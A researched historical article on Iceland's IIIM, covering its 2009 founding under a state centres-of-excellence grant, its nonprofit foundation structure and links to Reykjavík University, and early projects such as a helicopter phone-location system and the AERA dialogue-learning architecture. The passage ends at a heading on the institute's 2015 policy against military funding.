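# The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM): founding, history and ties to Reykjavík University

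## How the institute was founded, 2005 to 2010

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM, in Icelandic Vitvélastofnun Íslands ses.) is a small nonprofit on the campus of Reykjavík University that researches artificial intelligence, robotics, simulation and automation. Kristinn R. Thórisson, an AI researcher and professor at the university, founded it in 2009 and directs it. It is a self-governing foundation (sjálfseignarstofnun, the "ses." in the name), which means it has no owners and a board runs it for a stated purpose. IIIM's *A Bridge between Academia and Industry* gives that purpose as speeding up innovation in Iceland through automation, by connecting academic research with what engineers in industry need. Its daily work has consisted of contract work, prototypes and joint grant applications with Icelandic companies.

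Thórisson's own research has a more distant goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he also calls general machine intelligence. This means a machine that can learn and do many unrelated tasks in varied settings. Most of what is known about the institute's beginnings comes from him.

### The university and its AI laboratory

Iceland had about 319,000 inhabitants and seven accredited higher education institutions when *ERAWATCH Country Reports 2011* (Scordato and Aanstad, 2013) described its research system for the European Commission. The University of Iceland was by far the largest and the only one with a broad range of disciplines. Reykjavík University was among the smaller, specialised institutions and was new to research. According to its own chronology, it merged with the Iceland University of Technology in 2005, approved its first research strategy in 2007 and began formal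 doctoral programmes in 2008.

Thórisson had joined the university in 2004. He holds a psychology degree from the University of Iceland, a degree in behavioural engineering from the Florida Institute of Technology and a doctorate in media arts and sciences from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to an interview in Verktækni (2010), the magazine of Iceland's engineering associations. At MIT he built "communicative humanoids", computer characters that take part in face-to-face conversation. He then co-founded Radar Networks, an American company that tried to make web content readable by machines, and was its chief technology officer in 2002 and 2003. The biography in IIIM's *Newsletter* (2013) also lists work on a cognitive architecture (the overall design of a mind-like program) for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO, consulting for NASA and British Telecom, and teaching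 at Columbia University and at KTH in Stockholm.

In Reykjavík, Thórisson and his colleague Yngvi Björnsson set up the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA), which IIIM calls Iceland's first AI laboratory. IIIM dates the founding to 2005, but Thórisson has written that he and Björnsson had been running CADIA for four years when the financial crisis struck in late 2008, which would mean 2004. The interview in Verktækni, published in the summer of 2010, supports the later year because it dates the start of the laboratory's work to just over five years earlier, in the first half of 2005. CADIA would then have been about three and a half years old when the banks failed, and Thórisson seems to have either rounded up to four years or counted from his own arrival at the university.

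Two of CADIA's early projects matter for what followed. Björnsson led work on general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to work out how to play it well, unlike a chess program, which has its game built in. Thórisson told Verktækni that Björnsson's team had won the annual international competition two years running and narrowly missed a third win. The other project, led by Hannes Högni Vilhjálmsson, gave computer characters some social intelligence. CADIA ran it with CCP, the Reykjavík company behind the online game *Eve Online*, whose players steered spaceships and talked by instant message. CCP wanted richer social contact between characters, so it had a commercial reason to work with an AI laboratory before anyone asked it to help pay for an institute.

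Thórisson traced the idea of IIIM to a gap he saw in Icelandic research. He argued that turning a research idea into a product takes a lot of work, which often neither the university nor the company is well placed to do. Iceland had organizations for this in medicine but not in computer science. His models were the MIT Media Lab, where he had studied, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which had about 400 staff by 2010. He said he had already worked out much of the plan when he found that DFKI was running something similar. DFKI had helped Australians set up a similar institute and was now helping him.

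### The Centres of Excellence competition

The state created the opportunity to build the institute. Iceland's Science and Technology Policy Council, a body of ministers, scientists and business people under the prime minister, sets the direction of research policy. Rannís, the Icelandic Centre for Research, carries out much of that policy and runs most of the country's competitive research funds. In December 2007 the council passed a resolution naming the fields it wanted to strengthen, and in April 2008 it opened a call for centres of excellence and research clusters in those fields.

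*Marketing plan for centers of excellence and research cluster* is a notice about the first round from Matís, a state-owned food research company that had joined many of the bids. ("Marketing plan" is a mistranslation of *markáætlun*, a strategic programme.) Rannís received 82 ideas. A working group under the council picked ten, using the council's policy and the published criteria, and the council's science and technology committees approved the choice on 24 June 2008. The ten groups got money to write a full application, due in October. One of the programme's main goals was to strengthen links between universities, institutes, companies and government, in Iceland and abroad, which gave an obvious advantage to a proposal for an institute whose whole purpose was such links.

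Three of the ten won grants. Rannís' *Three programs given STPC grants* lists them as IIIM, the geothermal research cluster GEORG, and EDDA, a centre for research on gender, equality and diversity. GEORG promised to bring together the people who study, design and run geothermal plants, so that Iceland could remain a leader in the field. EDDA proposed to study the "Icelandic model" of gender equality, which had already attracted attention abroad. Both built on something Iceland was known for. IIIM, by contrast, was "a new research laboratory organized from the ground up", in a field where its founder could point to one young university group.

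Rannís described IIIM as a go-between for industry and academia. Companies tend to plan products about three years ahead, while academic theory may take more than nine years to become useful, and IIIM was to work in the period between. About 60% of its projects would answer questions from outside, and 40% would come from its own researchers. Its money would come from sponsors, competitive funds and consulting. According to the announcement, the sponsors came from robotics, food processing, manufacturing, energy research, finance and investing, but hardly any of them were still involved when the institute was founded.

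The sources agree on the length of the grants. Scordato and Aanstad report that the three centres started in 2009 and were planned to run for seven years, and Rannís (2018) dates the programme from 2009 to 2015.

### The crash and the missing partners

Iceland's banking system collapsed in October 2008, the month the full applications were due. The economy shrank by more than 10% over the next two years. Unemployment rose from 3.0% in 2008 to 7.6% in 2010, according to Sigurðsson (2014), in *ERAWATCH Country Reports 2012*. The króna fell from about 91 to the euro at the end of 2007 to an average of 172 in 2009. This mattered because the institute meant to recruit some of its staff from other countries, and a budget in krónur now bought little more than half as much abroad as when the council passed its resolution.

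Thórisson's account of the following months first appeared in a Danish government collection on research clusters in 2011, and IIIM reprinted it with corrections two years later. He writes that everything seemed ready in late 2008, with a seven-year grant in place and a number of companies agreeing to take part. The remaining steps were to enter the new body in the national register and sign agreements with the participants. Then the crash came, and "one by one the original parties pulled out", unsure whether they could still pay what they had promised. Thórisson does not name the parties that withdrew.

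The order of events was probably less tidy than this. If the full applications were due in October, the state could hardly have awarded the grant before the banks fell. Thórisson writes a little later that the grant was "still in the cards" but would depend on bringing in key companies. IIIM more likely had a strong application, or a conditional award, and was losing its industrial support while the state decided or waited for signatures. This would have been a problem for any bidder, but it was worse for IIIM because the institute planned to have companies put in money beforehand in return for royalty-free use of whatever it produced. Thórisson says Iceland had never seen such a model. Firms that did not know whether they would survive the year had little reason to try it.

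There were also few other firms to ask. Sigurðsson reports that five companies (Actavis, CCP, Decode Genetics, Marel and Össur) did about 70% of private research and development in Iceland in 2009. An international panel led by Christoffer Taxell, which advised the government that year, thought this dependence made the country's industrial research vulnerable.

The plan therefore came to depend on CCP. Apart from the university, Thórisson writes, CCP was the only interested party that exclusively developed software, and the project would lack credibility without it. He and his helpers drafted new contracts that set out what a funding member (a company or university that supports IIIM under contract) would get for its money, and the institute's role between academia and industry. CCP and the university both signed up, which Thórisson credits to the contracts. CCP's earlier dealings with CADIA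 probably helped too. Thórisson told Verktækni in 2010 that the company's good experience with the laboratory contributed a lot to its interest.

Thórisson thanks five people by name. Jörg Siekmann, one of the founders of DFKI, advised him throughout. Thórisson says only that he enlisted the help of the other four: John Vander Sande, the university's assistant rector; Ari K. Jónsson, dean of its School of Computer Science, who became rector in 2010; Vilhjálmsson, who ran the joint project with CCP; and Stacy Marsella, a researcher at the University of Southern California. Vander Sande and Jónsson could speak for the university and Vilhjálmsson knew CCP, so they may have helped in those ways, but Thórisson does not say so.

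The crash left the institute without the food processors, manufacturers and investors mentioned in the Rannís announcement. IIIM today names CADIA, Reykjavík University's School of Computer Science and CCP as its founding members. Slides from the school instead list the founding sponsors as the university, CCP and the Science and Technology Policy Council. CADIA and the school are both part of the university, so both lists amount to one university and one company, backed by state money.

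State funding was steadier than private funding, but it also fell. Public research budgets peaked in 2009 and dropped by about 18% over the next two years, as Scordato and Aanstad report. The government tried to spare the competitive funds but still cut them by 5% in 2011. These funds were already at a disadvantage because the budget process raised the fixed grants of universities and institutes more or less automatically with wages and prices, but not the money for competitive schemes.

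### How large was the grant?

Thórisson describes IIIM's founding grant as the second largest research grant in Iceland's history. IIIM writes on its current website that the government gave it "approximately one third of the largest award to R&D in Icelandic history". Neither source gives the amount.

Both descriptions can be true. In a competition with three winners, a third *of an award* sounds like a share of the whole programme. The website's "largest award" would then be the total for all three centres, and IIIM's part would be roughly equal to those of GEORG and EDDA. On that reading, IIIM's grant is the second largest if exactly one other grant was bigger, perhaps that of another winner. Both descriptions would also hold if IIIM received a third as much as the project with the largest grant and no grant fell in between, but this is a strained way to read the website. Both phrases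 may also describe the programme as a whole, which the institute moved up from second to first place between one text and the other. The safest version seems to be that IIIM received about a third of an unusually large programme.

Ordinary grants of the time give some idea of what "large" meant. Alþingi's *Rannsóknasjóðir sem heyra undir mennta- og menningarmálaráðuneytið* (2009), a set of papers for the parliament's education committee, covers the Research Fund, the main competitive fund for science. In 2009 the fund made 51 new grants, worth an average of 6.1 million krónur a year. Standard project grants were capped at 20 million over three years, and excellence grants, the largest kind, at 25 million a year. Even at the average yearly amount, a seven-year grant like IIIM's would have come to about 43 million, about twice the ceiling for a standard project, so its length alone would have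 made it stand out.

The state's strategic programmes had a budget of 160 million krónur in 2008, according to the same papers. Split evenly, a budget that size would give each of the three centres about 53 million a year, double the ceiling for excellence grants. This estimate is rough, since the papers do not divide the money by recipient and the figure is from the year before the centres started, but it makes the institute's boast plausible. The sums look smaller beside the state's total research spending, and Scordato and Aanstad judged that the new centres affected "a rather small share" of public funding.

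### Registration and the first staff

The institute was founded about a year after the crash, in 2009 according to IIIM and in late 2009 according to the university's slides. No source gives the exact date the foundation was registered. The seven-year programme was therefore nearly a year old before the institute that was to spend its money legally existed.

IIIM's public activity began in 2010. It posted an interview with Thórisson from the news site Midjan.is on 23 March and another, from the computing magazine *Tölvumál*, on 28 May under the title "Founding a Research Center". It also held a public founding event at the university, where Thórisson described how the institute came about. Verktækni, which went to press early that summer, called the founding ceremony recent. The university had moved to its new campus at Öskjuhlíð only that January.

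By then IIIM had five employees, two of them part-time, and planned to add two more before the end of the year. Its main industry partner was CCP. Thórisson told Verktækni that he wanted six to twelve companies to join within ten years, each on the scale of Össur, which makes artificial limbs, or Marel, which makes food-processing machines. If Icelandic companies would not join, he would look abroad. He was optimistic about starting in a recession because he thought things could only improve from there. He also said that researchers in a country without an army could set themselves apart by refusing money for weapons. The institute made this a written policy five years later.

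A year later, Thórisson wrote in his account for the Danish collection that the staff had grown to more than half a dozen researchers and engineers, and that the institute had won several competitive grants. It could not yet support itself, and he wrote that it needed more grants and more funding members to do so. He expected the next five years to determine whether it could.

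## The nonprofit model and the place inside Reykjavík University

The institute's legal form does not allow for owners, so to support itself it needed companies that would pay for research without owning any part of the institute.

### The legal form

The "ses." in IIIM's Icelandic name refers to its legal form under Alþingi's *Lög um sjálfseignarstofnanir sem stunda atvinnurekstur* (1999), which requires every foundation it covers to include the abbreviation or the full word in its name. The law covers self-governing foundations that earn money by selling goods or services, as IIIM does through contract work. The Ministry of Finance's *Act No 33/1999 respecting Foundations Engaging in Business Operations* (1999) is an English translation of the law without legal force.

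A foundation of this kind is created when someone irrevocably gives money or other assets, worth at least a million krónur, for a stated purpose. It has no shares, so a founder cannot later sell a stake. Until it is registered with the state, it can hold no rights or obligations, and anyone who signs for it is personally liable. Thórisson therefore had good reason to want the institute registered before it took on commitments.

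A board of at least three people, plus an alternate, runs the foundation. The managing director handles daily business and needs the board's authority for anything unusual or large. He may sit on the board but not chair it, and people who are not managing directors must hold most of the seats. Thórisson is the managing director and one of five board members. The chairman is Hlynur Halldórsson, a lawyer who specialises in technology and copyright.

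The foundation's statutes determine who appoints the board. If they have no rule on this, a council of representatives appoints it, or, if there is no council, the sitting members choose their successors. IIIM does not say in its published descriptions of itself which arrangement it has. The statutes do seem to have their own rules about the board, because the legal default is a four-year term and the board that took office in 2011 had a three-year one, according to IIIM's first newsletter, *Volume One* (2012). Four of the five full members from 2011 are still on the board, which could be because the board picks its own successors or because a founder kept reappointing them.

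How strictly nonprofit IIIM is depends largely on its statutes, because the law leaves the use of any surplus to them. The board may keep a reasonable sum in reserve and, after covering past losses, distribute the rest if the payment follows the statutes and suits the foundation's purpose and means. Board members and managers may not take more than normal pay for their work or borrow from the foundation.

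The statutes may also give founders special rights. If the statutes allow amendments, a change needs two thirds of the votes and the consent of those who contributed two thirds of the founding capital represented in the vote. If Reykjavík University supplied more than a third of that capital, it could probably block a change. No published source gives the founders' shares.

### What members gave and what they got

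Under the plan Rannís announced, companies would bring the institute difficult practical questions, and universities would bring doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty. Besides royalty-free use of the results, every subscribing member would have constant access to all the research. Thórisson (2018) calls this arrangement *Vizkubrunnurinn*, the well of wisdom, in the slides *Íslenskar vitvélar* ("Icelandic intelligent machines"). The idea is that the same basic technology can serve unrelated industries, so each member gets more from the institute than it could have paid for alone.

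This was a lot to ask of a company that worried about its rivals, because the work it paid for, on a problem it had brought, would be open to every other member for free. According to the slides, IIIM addresses this worry by never having more than one partner from any industry at a time. The institute also does not compete with its partners, according to the same slides, and most of the shared work is "pre-competitive", meaning that it is done before companies turn a technology into rival products. It is not clear whether the contracts that CCP and the university signed in 2009 already contained the one-partner rule.

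The rule suits Iceland better than it would a large economy. Össur in artificial limbs, Marel in food machinery and CCP in online games had their main competitors abroad, so the rule would have kept few other Icelandic companies from joining IIIM. But it could also shut out a young company in the same field as an existing partner, which is awkward for an institute the state funded to speed up innovation in general. The rule also applies only to partners "at a time", so it does not settle what happens when one company leaves and its rival joins.

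IIIM now counts open-source property among its assets. Anyone can use open-source software, including a paying member's rivals, so when IIIM releases its work this way, a partner is mostly paying for the researchers' time and some influence over what they work on.

### Between three years and nine

The institute's horizon of three to nine years reflected a difference in pace between academics and companies, which Thórisson described to Allan in *Master and Servant*, a 2015 *Iceland Review* profile. Academics often need a year or more just to publish, he said, and a company would go under on such a timetable. CADIA's Yngvi Björnsson gave the university's side in the 2012 newsletter, saying that research ends up in "dusty drawers" because the funding runs out, students come and go, or the academics have little interest in practical uses or don't know of any.

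CADIA's work with CCP on socially intelligent game characters is a good example. A product team with a release to finish can hardly spend years working out how a computer character should behave around others. A university group can, but making the result reliable enough for a commercial game takes a great deal of engineering that produces few papers. In the newsletter, Björnsson said that CADIA's research with a "world-leading game-development company", almost certainly CCP, had passed to IIIM for further development and commercialization. He called the route through IIIM invaluable for CADIA and hoped the project would become a showcase, though he was speaking in the institute's own publication and the work was still under way.

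IIIM also meant to bring companies' problems to academics. In Thórisson's diagrams, the institute analyses what a company needs and picks out the parts that call for research, which gives academics a sharper focus and sometimes a new subject. Emil Harðarson, who founded the clothing-app company Mesher, says in a testimonial on IIIM's website that the institute helped his company turn concrete problems into research questions, for instance for students' final projects.

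IIIM's target was 60% outside projects and 40% internal ones. Rannís explained the internal share as a way to ensure synergy between projects. An institute that only took orders could easily have become a consultancy doing unrelated jobs. The 40% also left room for research that Icelandic companies were unlikely to order, such as Thórisson's work on general intelligence, though the announcement does not give this as a reason. The announcement also does not specify whether the percentages refer to the number of projects, staff time or money. Without a definition or any later count, we cannot tell whether IIIM kept to the ratio.

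### The funding plan

IIIM also modeled its mix of state money, member contributions, competitive grants and consulting on DFKI. According to Thórisson's 2018 slides, the German institute had started from the same position 30 years earlier and now had 900 researchers in five cities, while its grants from national and local government had fallen from 100% of its income to 7%. The 7% presumably excludes competitive grants, which the slides list separately and which also often come from governments. DFKI also had more potential partners, since it could look across German industry, while Iceland had only about as many inhabitants as a mid-sized German city.

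Allan reports that IIIM received 400 million krónur (3.1 million dollars) from Rannís, which is the best figure for the state's contribution. He doesn't make clear whether this includes grants from outside the Centres of Excellence programme. If it all came from that programme, it averages about 57 million krónur a year over seven years, close to the estimate of 53 million for an even three-way split.

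The split was probably not even. EDDA, the gender research centre, received 35 million krónur a year in its last four years. If the three centres shared 160 million a year, as in the 2008 budget for strategic programmes, then 57 million for IIIM and 35 million for EDDA would leave about 68 million for the geothermal cluster GEORG. IIIM would then have had roughly a third of the total and the second-largest grant, which fits both of the descriptions that the institute and its founder have given. The figures come from different years, so the fit may be a coincidence, but an uneven split is a simpler explanation than three equal shares.

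EDDA's case also shows that the seven years of funding were not guaranteed. The programme's board renewed EDDA's grant for the remaining four years only after outside evaluators reported on the centre in late 2012. IIIM presumably had to pass the same kind of review.

Figures are missing for the other sources of income, including the membership payments from CCP and the university and the income from consulting. Yearly totals should exist, because the law requires a foundation to send its accounts to a state register within eight months of the end of each financial year, but IIIM's descriptions of its funding do not include them. In 2015, the last year of the programme, Allan wrote that the institute had about half the funding of similar initiatives abroad, without naming any, and that its ultimate aim was to become self-sufficient.

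### Ties to the university

IIIM's newsletter gives the institute's address as the second floor of the Nauthólsvík building of Reykjavík University, its main academic partner. IIIM writes that the founding grant allowed it to begin a close collaboration with the university's computer science department. IIIM does not publish the terms, such as whether it pays rent or who pays for a professor's hours at the institute.

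In his slides, Thórisson assigns academic AI research to CADIA and industrial AI research to IIIM, and links the two in a continuous cycle. In practice, the two organizations can be hard to tell apart. Many of the slides, including the one that lists IIIM's founding sponsors, carry the name of the university's School of Computer Science. Ágúst Hlynur Hólmgeirsson, IIIM's programmer and system administrator, was CADIA's system administrator from its founding.

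Students also work with both institutions. Jordi Bieger defended his doctoral thesis proposal, on "artificial pedagogy", at the university, and IIIM announced the defence on its website. He also wrote papers in 2014 and 2015 with Thórisson and Deon Garrett, a senior research scientist at IIIM, and Thórisson's slides list the papers among IIIM's publications. The university's doctoral student gains experience outside his department, and IIIM benefits from his research even though it cannot award his degree.

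In September 2011 the university hosted an international conference on intelligent virtual agents, which IIIM sponsored. Thórisson chaired it with Stacy Marsella, then the institute's associate director. CADIA gave presentations at IIIM's open day the following spring, and both CADIA and IIIM helped the School of Computer Science with a series of events on Alan Turing. ICE-TCS, a group of theoretical computer scientists, lists the school, CADIA and IIIM among the organisers of a seminar series on prize-winning computer scientists that ran from 2013.

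### Who decides

People with university posts are a minority on both of IIIM's boards, according to the *People* page of its website. Two of the five board members are professors at Reykjavík University: Thórisson and CADIA's Hannes Högni Vilhjálmsson. The other three are Halldórsson, the chairman; Sigríður Ólafsdóttir, a biochemist at the drug company Alvotech; and Þórunn Sigfúsdóttir of the software company Trackwell. In 2011 Thórisson was the only professor from the university on the board, and Gísli Hjálmtýsson, a venture capitalist who had been the university's dean of computer science until 2007, held the fifth seat.

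The advisory board has eight members. Björnsson, a professor and now CADIA's director, is the only one with a current post at the university. Two others used to work there: Hjálmtýsson, who moved over from the main board, and Finnur Oddsson, who once directed its MBA programmes. Most of the rest come from abroad, including Marsella, DFKI's co-founder Jörg Siekmann and Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab. Across the two boards, three of the thirteen members are professors at the university and two are former staff. Nobody on the page is listed as working at CCP, the only company among the founding members.

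The board decides by simple majority unless the statutes set another rule, so the two professors cannot outvote the other three members. The law also bars a board member or managing director from handling a contract with a third party in which they have a substantial interest that could conflict with the foundation's. It does not specify whether a professor's job at the university counts as such an interest. If the job does count, Thórisson and Vilhjálmsson would have to leave any agreement between IIIM and the university to the other three members. Under the default rules, three of the five members are enough for a valid meeting.

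Legally, then, IIIM's own board decides its budget and contracts and appoints its managing director. The university can influence these decisions through the people it employs and perhaps through rights in the statutes. It could also put pressure on the institute as its host, depending on the terms for the offices. It is less clear who owns the results. A program written by a professor with posts at both institutions, or by a doctoral student working with IIIM's staff, could belong to either one, and the published descriptions of the membership model do not cover such cases.

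IIIM's 2015 policy against military funding is the clearest example of a decision it made on its own. Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) reports that the institute's staff and board adopted it unanimously. They could not bind the university, so the policy covers Thórisson's work for the institute but not his work as a professor in the same building.

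## Research and industrial projects in the first years

In its first years, IIIM worked on practical problems brought by companies and public bodies, while Thórisson and a few colleagues worked on AGI, largely with money that the university held. Thórisson and Deon Garrett did both, writing papers on general intelligence and a study for industry. Pei Wang, another IIIM researcher, and Eric Nivel, a CADIA engineer affiliated with the institute, also worked on AGI. Others had their own projects, including Guðrún Fema Ólafsdóttir, who simulated how human tissue grows, hoping to find a way to model complex processes without a full mathematical description.

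### Finding lost hikers by phone

In November 2011 a young man got lost on an Icelandic glacier. He phoned for help but could not describe where he was, and about 500 people joined the search, up to 80 of them on the ice at once. Óskar H. Valtýsson, head of communications at the national power company Landsvirkjun, decided there had to be a way to use the phone as a beacon. He took the idea to Rögg, a small technology company in Reykjavík. Its founder, Baldvin Hansson, told the story in the institute's September 2013 newsletter (IIIM (2013)).

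Their system, NORRIS, turns a helicopter into a flying phone mast. Urgent Communications' *Iceland-based Rögg works with Range Networks to develop search-and-rescue technology* describes the main steps. Rescuers first get the missing person's subscriber number from the phone company. When the person's phone connects to the helicopter, the system measures how long signals take to travel there and back, which gives the distance to the phone but not its direction. Readings from several points along the flight path narrow down the position, which the crew sees on an iPad map. The missing person only needs to have the phone on.

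IIIM supplied the algorithms that calculate the position. This was hard because the GSM phone standard measures signal delay in steps worth about 550 metres. Hansson promised a precision of at least 60 metres from up to 35 kilometres away, according to Fierce Network's *Range Networks OpenBTS enables helicopter based GSM network*. Hansson also said the team had applied the mathematics of GPS to phone signals. This may be why IIIM mentions GPS signals in its account, although the company that supplied the hardware said the system needed no GPS.

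In the newsletter, Thórisson wrote that the Coast Guard was already using NORRIS, and called it the first complete deployment of the institute's work in an industrial product. Hansson said in the same issue that the Coast Guard was still field-testing it. The tests and the rescues overlapped. Haverdee (2013) reported on the helicopter news site HeliHub that a Coast Guard crew used the equipment on 11 September 2013 to find a hiker near Svínafellsjökull, at night and in rain, with ground visibility of about five metres. The hardware supplier counted 15 tests and four real searches. It also said that some of these searches had involved 500 people, but it may have confused them with the 2011 search that gave Valtýsson the idea, which was the same size.

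Haverdee credits Rögg and does not mention IIIM, so the evidence for the institute's share comes from the two partners. That evidence is still fairly good, because Hansson was the customer and described a specific contribution. In his testimonial on IIIM's website, he says the algorithms went straight into Rögg's software and made the product "unique in the world". His description of what IIIM delivered fits his earlier interview, but "unique in the world" is closer to advertising.

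### Artificial knees and police patrols

The work for Össur is harder to judge. In 2014 Garrett and Thórisson wrote a technical report on using machine learning to help artificial knees adapt to their surroundings, which IIIM (2015) lists among its publications. Allan writes that machine learning in this project "makes prosthetics better adapt to their users", which sounds like a working product. Össur is more cautious in its testimonial, crediting the institute with "analyses" that introduced the company to unexplored methods and "could" keep it at the front of its field. This is what one would expect from a customer that had received a promising study, and it doesn't show that Össur used the results in an artificial knee.

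In 2015, IIIM was developing software for the National Commissioner of the Icelandic Police to run on new mobile devices that officers would carry on patrol. Allan writes that the success of this project and the one with Össur had already been demonstrated, but does not explain how. The police appear on IIIM's list of collaborators, but not among its testimonials. Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* lists a 2015 workshop paper with L. Chrpa on automated planning for incident management. The paper may have come out of the police work, but its subject is broad enough that it could have had another origin.

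### The schemes for startups

Bala Kamallakharan, an investor and reserve member of IIIM's board, told IIIM's newsletter in March 2013 that people often did not know the institute's research applied to their industry, and he recommended more outreach. In October 2014 the institute and CADIA launched the High-Tech Highway (Hátæknihraðbraut) at an AI festival that drew over 100 people to the university. Startups could bring their technical problems to researchers at both and get advice on software design, AI, simulation, grant applications or dealing with investors.

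The Accelerator was for companies that had been through the Highway, or were otherwise ready for a closer partnership. It had four kinds of collaboration:

- **Free consulting**: about eight hours over two months, with an upper limit of about a year, to pick apart the company's ideas and problems.
- **Joint grant proposals**: about 20 hours of help with the writing, with IIIM as co-applicant.
- **Collaborative research**: a joint project of under 40 hours.
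- **Contract work**.

Most young companies started with the free consulting. A successful one might then apply for a grant with IIIM and go on to joint research, or do some research first and order contract work later. IIIM required the first three kinds of collaboration to be highly valuable to the startup and, in most cases, to the institute as well.

This nearly reversed the founding plan, under which companies would pay in advance for access to research. Few startups could have afforded to, so the institute gave away some hours and hoped to earn them back through shared grants and contracts. IIIM called the launch highly successful because many startups came forward with problems, but it did not report how many went on to a grant or contract.

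### HUMANOBS and the summer school

The largest basic research project was HUMANOBS, short for "Humanoids that Learn Socio-Communicative Skills by Observation". According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, it aimed to create a virtual television host that would learn its job by watching people and could then interview guests and run a ten-minute programme. By the end, the host's social skills were supposed to match those of an average human host.

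Reykjavík University held and coordinated the grant. *HUMANOBS*, a copy of the EU's project data, lists five other partners, from Britain, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, and gives the EU's contribution as €2.025 million out of a total cost of €3.11 million. IIIM is not on the list because the project started in January 2009, before the institute existed.

CADIA did most of the Icelandic research, and IIIM made a much smaller contribution. Nivel led the project with Thórisson, and the main technical report came out under the university's name. Thórisson was the only author who also gave IIIM as an affiliation. IIIM did have a related grant of its own, for research on machines that learn to hold a conversation. Rannís lists the grant as *Robust Continuous Machine Learning of Complex Realtime Communication*, with 19.1 million krónur for 2011 to 2013, and one of the resulting papers it lists is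 about the HUMANOBS system.

The institute was more visible at the final event, a summer school on AGI at the university from 1 to 15 August 2012, about a month after the EU grant period ended. Thórisson organised it with Garrett, Wang and Nivel, with funding from the EU grant, the university and IIIM. The lecturers had quite different ideas about how to build a general intelligence. Selmer Bringsjord argued for logic, while Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach presented their own architectures, OpenCog and MicroPsi. Participants also discussed whether AGI would need new programming languages. Nivel and Thórisson thought it would and had created one, Replicode, for programs that write parts of themselves.

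### How AERA learned to hold an interview

HUMANOBS produced a system called AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. The name means, roughly, that the program keeps producing its own parts, acts on its own goals and can inspect its own workings. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues tested AERA with an agent called S1 (*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2013).

S1 started with a "seed" of knowledge that contained a few commands (move a hand, grab, release, point), the categories of things it could perceive, some rules about what the commands did, and a few goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which S1 achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question.

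Two people then talked to each other through a kind of video call, in which each saw the other as an animated figure at a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software picked out their words and tone of voice. S1 received all of this as it happened, and learned from it in the following way:

1. It used the rules it already had to predict what would happen next.
2. When a prediction failed, or a goal succeeded unexpectedly, it looked through the preceding events and guessed which of them had been the cause.
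3. It turned each guess into a small new rule and replaced the particular values with variables, so that the rule could cover similar cases.
4. It gave new rules little weight at first, trusted them more when their predictions came true, and dropped the ones that did badly.
5. It ran the rules forwards to predict and backwards to plan, working from a goal to the steps that would lead there.

S1 learned in this way that it had to grab an object before it could move it, and that an interviewer can get an object moved by asking the other person to do it. Once it could predict the main events of the conversation, it took the role of one of the two people.

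| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Getting someone to move blocks | Interview about recycling |
| Vocabulary | About a dozen words | 100 words |
| Time spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The zero error counts are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The team checked its own videos for errors. In the first experiment S1 watched two of its developers, and in the second it talked to someone it had already watched. The team also limited the speech recogniser to the 100 permitted words because it made too many mistakes otherwise.

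A statistical comparison of the timing gives some further support. One pattern of 49 events occurred in the same order and at similar intervals whether two humans were talking or S1 had taken either role. But I think the best evidence is a small variation on the second experiment, in which the interview had a time limit. S1 had seen the human interviewer interrupt near the end. When its interviewee deliberately dawdled over the first questions, which it had never seen anyone do, S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would run over. This suggests that it had learned the purpose of interrupting as well as the usual timing.

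The main weakness was scale. With about eight times as many words, S1 needed to watch for about 480 times as long. The comparison is imperfect because the second task also had more objects, more gestures and no fixed grammar, but Nivel and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of possible sentences. They wrote that it was too early to claim that the approach would scale, and a 100-word interview about recycling was still far short of what an average television host does. AERA also learned only from unexpected events, had trouble with hidden causes and could not yet run curiosity-driven experiments.

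Nivel told the newsletter in 2013 that the next version would support academic research for at least five more years, and that he planned to release it as open source by the end of the year. Papers on attention and curiosity in this kind of system won the Kurzweil Prize at the AGI conferences of 2012 and 2013, and one on S1 won an award at another conference in 2014. Judging by the titles on Thórisson's publication list, he and his students then moved from dialogue to cumulative learning, cause and effect, and machines that explain their own decisions. In 2020 he published a general theory of cumulative learning, based partly on systems he had already built. S1's interviews are now dated as conversation, but the idea of a machine that starts from a small seed and reasons about causes remained central to his research.

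### Simulating banks

Jacky Mallett, a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT and an affiliate researcher at IIIM, treated the banking system as a distributed computer system, like the internet, in which money circulates as packets of information. Engineers have long experience of finding faults in such systems, and IIIM hoped the same methods would help explain why credit crises like Iceland's in 2008 keep coming back.

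In *Description of the Operational Mechanics of a Basel Regulated Banking System*, Mallett (2012) described how banks work under the international Basel rules in enough detail to program, and asked readers to report national differences. Her simulator records every transaction by double-entry bookkeeping, as a real bank does. In *Threadneedle*, Mallett (2015) presented it as a test bed in which researchers can change regulations, loan types or borrowers' behaviour and see how the economy responds. IIIM called the simulator the world's first "atomic level" simulation of the financial system, and described her findings, which challenged textbook accounts of bank lending, as controversial but empirically founded.

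### Traffic between the two lines

The founding plan called for exchange in both directions between academic research and industry. Garrett's work is the most likely example of academic research that reached a company. Under the Rannís grant, he and his colleagues extended reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to quantities that vary continuously. The angle of a knee joint is one such quantity, so the research had an obvious use at Össur, although it is unclear whether Garrett applied the same methods there.

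Influence in the other direction is harder to find. The television host was in the plan for HUMANOBS before IIIM had any industrial members, so their problems can't have shaped it. Rögg needed the mathematics of positioning and got a working system in under two years without help from AERA. But Nivel and colleagues intended AERA to eventually control machinery such as robots, power grids and industrial plants, which Icelandic companies build or run. On the institute's horizon of three to nine years, a system it demonstrated in 2013 would have been due in industry between 2016 and 2022.

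## From industrial partner to critic of military and mainstream AI, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, the last year of its founding grant, IIIM decided to refuse military funding, which had paid for much of the world's AI research. It printed its Ethics Policy for Peaceful R&D in a newsletter dated May and announced the policy on 31 August in the press release *IIIM's New Ethics Policy Aims for Peaceful Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The newsletter may have come out well after its cover date, because on 3 September IIIM (2015) was still directing readers to it as the latest issue.

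### The policy and the 5-15 rule

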